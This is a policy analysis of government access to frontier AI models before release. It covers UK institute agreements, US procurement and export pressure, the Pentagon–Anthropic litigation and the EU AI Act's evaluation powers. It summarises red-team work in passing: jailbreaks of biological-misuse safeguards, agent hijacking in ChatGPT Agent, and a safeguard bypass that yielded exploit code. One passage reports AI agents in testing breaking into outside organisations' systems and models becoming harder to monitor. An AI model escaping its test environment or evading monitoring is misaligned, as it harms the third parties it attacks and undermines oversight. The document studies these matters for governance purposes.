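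The published texts are probably not the whole arrangement. All three leave room for separate binding agreements, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to the company's "respective agreements" with the two institutes. Google DeepMind also signed a separate research memorandum with the UK institute. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data, joint publications, and early work on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects. Joint papers are a reasonable way to do research, but they can't replace an evaluator's own findings, because the company helps write them.

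The memoranda also cover business as well as testing. OpenAI's includes possible investment in British AI infrastructure, and Google DeepMind's includes a possible "Gemini for Government" service. A clause in the Google DeepMind memorandum is meant to keep the two separate by providing that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts. This protects procurement but doesn't stop ministers from being lenient with a company whose investment they want.

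The wording of the February 2025 text secures little. In September 2026, Anthropic left the institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 without breaking any promise in the text, because the two sides could continue their "research collaboration" without that model. The Cabinet Office likewise told the Financial Times that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time. But similar limits had applied to Mythos 5, which the institute did test. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident involving the institute's agents, though that wouldn't explain why comparable American organisations got the new model.

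British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies would keep new models from the institute. It would be the second time in a month that Anthropic had done so.

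### The case for voluntary terms

Voluntary agreements are quick to set up. The UK institute was testing unreleased models within about three months of its launch, and the US institute had signed agreements with its first two developers within ten months. Neither had to wait for a legislature to define a frontier model or decide which documents a company should hand over.

The terms can also change during testing. Between May and August 2025, British testers looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened a prototype, the testers attacked it again, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI let the testers read the reasoning of its internal models that watch for misuse, and switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. It also built special test configurations in response to their findings. The testers filed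 more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says that by the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings during its development that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing it.

American testers had a similar success with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. They found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but combining them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre had received early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the released version, so the exercise is stronger evidence for continuing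 cooperation than for testing before launch.

Trust seems to have made deeper access possible. Anthropic's work with the British and American institutes began as consultations and grew into testing at several stages of development, at times with daily contact. One jailbreak found by an institute led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Companies may be more willing to share an early prototype with people who help them fix it than with an inspector who might punish them for its flaws.

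This supports the claim that voluntary access can go deeper than a law would compel. Legislators have to specify in advance what a company must provide, and few would have thought to ask for the reasoning of a misuse monitor. A company acting under compulsion may also supply only what the law lists. The argument is plausible, but neither company's account compares voluntary with compulsory access. A law could also set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more.

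Voluntary agreements benefit both developers and governments. Developers get skilled attackers with national security knowledge to test their safeguards, and they can tell customers that a government has done so. The executive order gives developers a say in which partners receive a model early, and it directs officials to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, some of which may become customers, get access to covered models. The agreements also have a political benefit for developers such as OpenAI, which wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger national centre and under a single national regime. Governments learn about upcoming models and can press for fixes before launch. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the UK institute's purpose as both informing governments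 about AI's risks and helping developers make their systems more secure.

However, cooperating with the government doesn't guarantee that a developer can keep a model available. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before release and had explicit approval to deploy it, but users lost access to the model in June 2026 because of export controls.

### The developer still chooses

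Under voluntary terms, however, the developer decides what the evaluator sees and when. The reported successes come from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025, and they mostly concern safeguards, which a company can usually fix before launch. A finding that the model itself is too dangerous to release would hurt the company far more.

Developers' choice of which models to submit can also distort the overall record. If they submit nine models they feel comfortable with and hold back one that worries them, the evaluator could test all nine perfectly and still give ministers too reassuring a picture of the industry. Nobody has shown that developers select models this way, and commercial or diplomatic reasons could explain the recent refusals equally well. But the evaluator can't rule out such selection by testing the nine more carefully.

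Defenders of voluntary terms can answer that refusing brings a company bad publicity and official displeasure. This pressure can be strong enough in the US to make it doubtful that the agreements are voluntary, though it appears to be weaker in Britain. The evaluator is under pressure too, and may soften a finding so that the company keeps providing new models.

Publicity penalizes a refusal only if people hear about it. The Mythos 5.1 refusal became public because people familiar with the decision spoke to a newspaper. The published British memoranda do not require either side to disclose that a test did not take place.

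## Government pressure without a licensing law

An American developer that refuses a government test breaks no law. But refusing may still hurt the company in other ways, because the government also buys its products, controls its exports and decides which suppliers the armed forces may use. If the company thinks officials might use these powers against it, it can feel pressure to agree even if they never threaten to.

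### Procurement as a condition of sale

Procurement, the process by which a government buys things, is the least dramatic source of pressure and could turn out to be the most durable. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that buying rules could make pre-release testing a condition of sale even though Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement. The federal government is the largest buyer in its market, writes that market's rules and controls who gets in. The main American developers already supply it, and all of them want more of its business. Tillipman describes three routes from a voluntary scheme to a requirement:

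1. **Statute.** Congress can set a purchasing standard. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to keep a separate federal version, and other large buyers began to ask for the same paperwork. Congress has passed nothing similar for frontier models.
2. **Formal executive action.** A president issues an order, the White House budget office turns it into guidance, and agencies write the guidance into contracts. President Trump's order against "woke AI" has already gone this way. The Department of Energy now treats compliance with the resulting principles as material to winning a contract and getting paid.
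3. **Informal contract terms.** An agency can give credit for taking part in testing when it compares bids, or count it when judging whether a company is a responsible supplier. This needs no new law or regulation, so outsiders may only see it one contract at a time.

A requirement can enter a contract competition as a floor or as a scoring advantage, which Tillipman calls a discriminator. A floor is pass/fail, so a company that hasn't taken part in government testing can't win. With a scoring advantage, the company can still bid but starts behind. If an agency marks bids out of 100 and gives 10 points for taking part, a company that stays out has to beat a participating rival by more than 10 points on everything else. Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate. The agency can later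 turn it into a floor.

Government pressure without a licensing law has two precedents. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving the security of cloud services, began as budget office guidance. It soon became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which sets security levels for defence contractors, grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information, and the Pentagon now enforces it through a contract clause.

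The pressure can also reach developers that have no federal contract, because many contractors build their services on someone else's model. If a contractor certifies that its product meets a federal requirement and the model inside it doesn't, the contractor may be liable for a false claim, so it has good reason to demand the same commitment from the model's developer.

Tillipman's argument is a forecast. She wrote in June 2026, before officials had finished the testing framework, and she doesn't cite a contract that already rewards participation in frontier testing. Both of her precedents became requirements, so they don't show how many federal preferences faded away. CMMC took more than a decade, partly because industry fought it. But the mechanism is ordinary, and agencies have a practical reason to use it. Few of them could judge a frontier model's cyber abilities on their own, so a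 completed government evaluation would be convenient for a buyer to cite.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Contractors rarely walk away from the federal government, according to Tillipman, but Anthropic refused its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the company insisted on prohibiting two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk.

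A supply-chain designation lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. The Pentagon relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic, so the dispute went to two courts. One statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic petitioned that court on 9 March 2026. It challenged the government's other measures before a federal judge in San Francisco.

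In the early rulings, the San Francisco judge blocked the wider ban on Claude in late March, but the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's exclusion in force in April. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering federal technology, this meant that Anthropic was out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

The final rulings split too. In late August the California court blocked the parallel designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security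 risk. Most developers that keep updating their models have some such ability, so the reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the exclusion stands until it does. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026) wrote in late November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to the request because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases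 since 2018.

This dispute matters to evaluators because other developers saw a disagreement over contract terms lead to a security designation and months of litigation. No part of the dispute concerned evaluators' access.

### June and July 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The order could cover foreigners inside the US because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export wherever they are. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. As the company described it, the order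 had no exception for allied governments, so it appeared to cover British state testers as well.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tests on older and weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same exploit code.

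Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in finding the flaw minor. The company reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department recalled a product over a weakness in safeguards that its own experts considered strong.

On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", in the company's words (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

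Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had by then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June and, according to the same report, wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

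OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the US government had to approve customers first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It also warns that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the company made the model generally available on 9 July.

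An informal request like this one has no legal force, but OpenAI received it two weeks after its main rival had lost two products to a legal order, and it could easily imagine the consequences of refusing. A request is also harder to challenge. Anthropic could take the Pentagon's designation to court, but OpenAI had agreed to what officials asked and had no order to appeal.

### Is it licensing?

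The government denies that developers need its permission to release a model. A White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted", that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies", and that any testing or meetings are voluntary. The official pointed to the disclaimer in the June executive order. This is legally correct, since no statute or rule requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. But it is a poor description of the Fable case, in which the government used a binding order to decide who could have a model already on sale.

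| Feature of an ordinary licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Law requires permission before release | No | No |
| Government influences who gets the model | Yes, by order, after release | Yes, by request, before release |
| Published standard to meet | No | No |
| Legal penalty for going ahead anyway | Yes, under export law | None known |

Critics on both sides of American politics still call the result licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argues that the executive order in effect set up an involuntary preapproval regime. Its main complaint is that nobody knows the requirements. It says even the administration didn't seem to know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

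The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but that together the steps let the president determine what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. Its main concern is abuse. In one of its hypothetical examples, the White House secretly names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a model before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

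The Center's claim that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests goes further than the evidence. It could describe the Pentagon dispute, but the events of June don't show what would happen to a company that refused a test, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had refused one. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards for weeks before launch, and OpenAI did what officials asked.

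It is also unclear whether officials were following a policy or acting on a grudge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published the day after the order, suggested that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. Two weeks later, Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the GPT-5.6 request as showing that Anthropic was not being singled out. The request does make a pure grudge less likely, but officials approached OpenAI with a conversation, whereas they sent Anthropic a legal order late on a Friday. They might have treated the companies differently because Fable was already public, or because of hostility between the administration and Anthropic.

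"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to these models over about four weeks. It is harder to say whether a lasting system exists, because the framework that officials completed in August is secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see the details. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This is close to what the critics allege.

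In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The last question matters a great deal to the UK institute, which lost its pre-release access to Anthropic's newest model in September. A ban on sharing could explain the loss, but nobody outside the process can check. Some of this secrecy seems unnecessary. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

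A real licence would give the developer things it lacks here, such as a standard to aim at and a decision it can contest. When Trump cancelled the signing of the executive order in May 2026, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that without it the government would get access through back channels, on terms set case by case. Trump signed a version a week later, and officials dealt with both companies case by case anyway. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. PYMNTS found in *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) that some people in the industry had begun to miss the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

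### What pressure does to an evaluation

Pressure probably gets evaluators more access. Anthropic promised greater access in June, in the same post that announced the end of the export controls. But it had already worked with American evaluators for nearly two years, and OpenAI had begun discussing the GPT-5.6 release with officials before the order against Anthropic. The events of June may have deepened this existing cooperation and made it harder to withdraw.

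This pressure is likely to make developers less candid with evaluators. A report of one narrow weakness led to two models being withdrawn within days of launch, even though the government had tested them for weeks beforehand. Anthropic has since promised to tell officials about "significant" jailbreaks, but someone at the company has to decide which ones are significant, knowing what happened last time. A nervous developer could read the word narrowly, put less in writing, or give evaluators only what they request. No public evidence shows that any developer has done this, and developers also have a reason to disclose flaws, because officials would presumably react worse to one the company had hidden. Any loss of candour would matter, because the most productive testing so far has depended on companies volunteering things that evaluators wouldn't have known to ask for.

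An agreed scale of severity would help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same work. If officials committed to acting only above a certain score, a company could report a minor flaw without risking its product. However, the companies proposed the scale, and it does not bind the government.

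Government pressure also mixes the jobs of tester, customer and gatekeeper. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 while its testing centre assessed the safeguards. The centre then tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI waited to release it. In March it had agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the platform through which federal agencies try out and adopt AI tools. A technical finding by this small office can therefore affect a company's exports, launch date and government sales. This has some merit, because companies and ministers can easily ignore a finding that has no consequences. But a developer facing a gatekeeper will prepare specifically to pass the test, and the testers will know that a false alarm could cost the company a lot of money.

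Government access to a model can serve two purposes, testing it and using it. An evaluator needs the model for a limited time, often with its safeguards off, to find out what it can do. An agency that uses the model needs a reliable service for as long as its work lasts, and the developer may want to restrict what that work includes. A company can agree to one kind of access and refuse the other. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced a renegotiated testing agreement with Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that two weeks later government lawyers defended the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, even though officials were looking for a way to use its Mythos model against cyber threats.

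The separation is weakest at the NSA, which has the job of deciding which models are covered under the executive order and also has its own reasons to want them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access to the model. A permitted-use clause could forbid such an agency from using a test model in operations, but the Pentagon dispute gave developers a reason to doubt that they could insist on that limit without facing consequences.

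## Legal powers to demand access

A developer that gives access voluntarily can stop, as Anthropic did with the UK institute in September 2026. Official pressure makes stopping riskier, but companies can't know in advance what officials will demand or how they will respond to a refusal. A statute can set out both. The European Union has had such a statute in force since August 2026, and Britain is still debating whether to pass one. In the US, several states have laws on frontier models, but these mostly require documents rather than access to the models.

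### What a statute has to specify

The two sides of a voluntary agreement can settle details as they go, but a reluctant company can refuse anything a statute doesn't require. Legislators therefore have to decide in advance what triggers the duty to give access, when it applies, how deep the access goes, who may test, who keeps what secret, how the developer can appeal, and what the penalty is for refusing.

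The power to demand access can apply to models above a certain size, measured for example by the computing power used in training, or above a certain level of danger, such as a score on a cyber test. Size is easier to check but only loosely related to danger. A danger threshold is better targeted, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Legislators can make testing routine for every model above the threshold, or allow it only when officials have grounds for concern. They also have to decide when the right to test begins. If it begins when a model goes on sale, the evaluator can't warn anyone before the release, but starting during training would cover models the company may never sell.

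If a law grants only a right to "access", a developer could comply by providing only a customer account, so the law has to list deeper kinds of access or let officials choose them. It also has to specify whether the agency can send outside experts, because a developer will object to sharing secrets with someone who works for a rival. Confidentiality rules have to cover those experts as well as officials.

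Appeals matter mainly because they can delay testing. If an appeal suspends the test, a company can release the model before the court rules. The penalty for refusing access has to exceed what the company gains by refusing. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so a single fine of that size would hardly affect its decision.

### The European Union's powers, step by step

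The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It prefers to start by talking. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. There are four of these powers:

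1. **Requests for information.** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to draw up, plus anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request has to state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluation.** The AI Office can test the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission request access to the model for this purpose.
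3. **Measures.** Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the listed grounds.

The Commission's edition of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, marks passages changed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. It marks no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 101.

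The AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers to its information requests don't show whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to matter across the Union. The Act mentions in particular investigations that follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. In either case, the office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

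The Act therefore lets the Commission investigate models but doesn't set up routine testing of every new one. The UK institute can test a model simply because it is new and likely to be capable, whereas the AI Office needs either a gap in its information or a systemic risk to investigate. The systemic risk ground is probably broad enough to cover most leading models.

### How deep the Commission can go

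Article 92 mentions source code and APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another, but leaves the details to further rules. The European Commission set these out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August. Access can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". No provider is known to have voluntarily given a state evaluator that much access.

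The regulation also bars developers from imposing technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set a minimum speed so that the interface isn't too slow to use. It can also order the developer to switch off logging where this is necessary to protect the evaluation, whereas the UK institute can only ask a developer to do so.

The regulation's list doesn't name reduced-safeguard models, but employee-level access should cover one if the company's own staff use it. The list doesn't include staff time either, so although the Commission can demand written information, it has no express right to an engineer's help. The regulation also doesn't set a testing period. Each decision requesting access has to state the tools, components, conditions and time limit, and a developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons.

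When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and maintain adequate security. A developer can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

This test of independence could be awkward to apply, because private evaluators who have experience with closed models usually gained it by working with developers. The regulation tells the Commission to consider such contracts, but they don't automatically disqualify an evaluator. Applying the test strictly would leave the Commission mostly with academics who have never had deep access to a leading model, while applying it loosely could allow a developer's recent contractor to examine that developer.

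Under *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), everyone involved in applying the Act must protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission should test the model on the company's servers instead of taking a copy of the weights.

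The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it would be €600 million for a developer with €20 billion in turnover and €15 million for one with €100 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend the Commission's decision.

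### Unreleased models

It is doubtful that the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models before release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model to exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before that point, except testing in real-world conditions.

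The Commission reads its powers more broadly. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. A company must also tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will rank among the most advanced, which suggests that the Act covers models in development. But this duty doesn't give the Commission a right to test those models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment when a product enters the market.

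The dispute began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The Commission could answer that an agent attacking a real company is operating in "real-world conditions". That argument has some force, but the Act uses "real-world conditions" to describe planned trials, and an accidental escape fits that description badly.

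The implementing regulation gives some support to the Commission's reading. It lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if the Commission finds an apparent infringement. This power would make little sense if the Commission could act only after a release. However, an implementing regulation can't widen the law it implements.

Most leading developers already sell models in the EU, so the Commission can at least ask them how they test and secure their systems. Until a court rules or lawmakers amend the law, it will remain unclear whether the Commission can insist on testing their next models before launch. The EU's legal power may therefore secure less pre-deployment testing than the UK institute has often obtained by asking.

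### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Soares reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. The Office asked how developers protect their models, allow independent outside testing and monitor models after release. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions.

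OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. According to Constantin, Euronews reported that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

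*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. As of late November, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. Nobody yet knows how a company would respond to a demand for employee-level access, or how the Commission would handle it.

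### The British debate

British politicians were discussing compulsory testing before the institute's recent troubles. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee responded to suggestions that some developers had not given the institute the access they had promised. Its report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), asked the government to name any developer that refused access and to explain the company's reasons. This modest step needed no new legal power, but it would have made refusals public without a leak to a newspaper.

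The Labour government that took office in July 2024 used the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, to say it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a bill within a year. He said it would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The bill would have addressed both developers' control over access and ministers' control over the institute. Two years later, no such bill had become law.

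Ministers have since become less definite. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system to Parliament on 8 July 2026 but said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He noted that the institute had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. This was his best evidence against legislating, and it weakened two months later when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

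A British statute might not have changed that outcome. A law that applied only to models sold in Britain would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was then limited to selected American organisations. Parliament could instead impose the duty on any company that does substantial business in Britain, including for models it hasn't yet offered there. A developer might then sell less in Britain, and an American government that objected to foreign testing could force it to break either British or American rules.

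Any bill would also have to define what the institute can test. eWeek points out that a requirement could cover only the base model, or the whole agent with its tools, passwords and network access. The whole agent is closer to what causes harm, but it is harder to define in law because a developer can change an agent's tools without changing the model.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

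The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the US Department of Energy. Developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request. They couldn't deploy a model without complying, and violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

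Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act a year later. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost up to about $91 million, less than a third of the EU's maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

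The draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately, and Politico published in October 2026, would give the government much less control. As TNW described it, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The court requirement would protect companies from sudden orders like the one that took Fable 5 off the market, but officials would find it hard to prove such a risk without good access to the model beforehand. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later promised to rewrite.

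States have gone further than Congress in passing laws, but not in testing models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

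| Law or bill | Status | Main duties | Who examines the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Supply documents, and model access on request | The Commission or its experts |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Before Congress | Join a federal testing programme and supply code, data and weights on request | The Department of Energy |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | The developer |
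| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish, report and undergo annual audits | A private auditor, as far as the audit requires |

Documents and audits are still useful to a state evaluator. The evaluator can use an incident report to decide what to test, and prosecutors can act on a false statement in a published framework. But an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures without finding out what the model can do. Private auditors also normally lack a government's secret knowledge.

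### Constitutional limits in the US

American legislators who wanted to copy the EU's powers would face constitutional objections based on property, searches and speech. Careful drafting can probably meet all three.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides, and it objected when the law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and to use it in considering competitors' applications. Whether this was a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency might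 use or disclose its data, and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but couldn't block the programme.

Testing a model in confidence is therefore probably not a taking. The risk of a taking arises when officials publish a trade secret or pass it to someone who can exploit it. A statute could warn developers that they must disclose some information to sell a model, but the Supreme Court has since limited that approach. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. It distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, so a developer and the government would presumably argue over which of the two a frontier model resembles.

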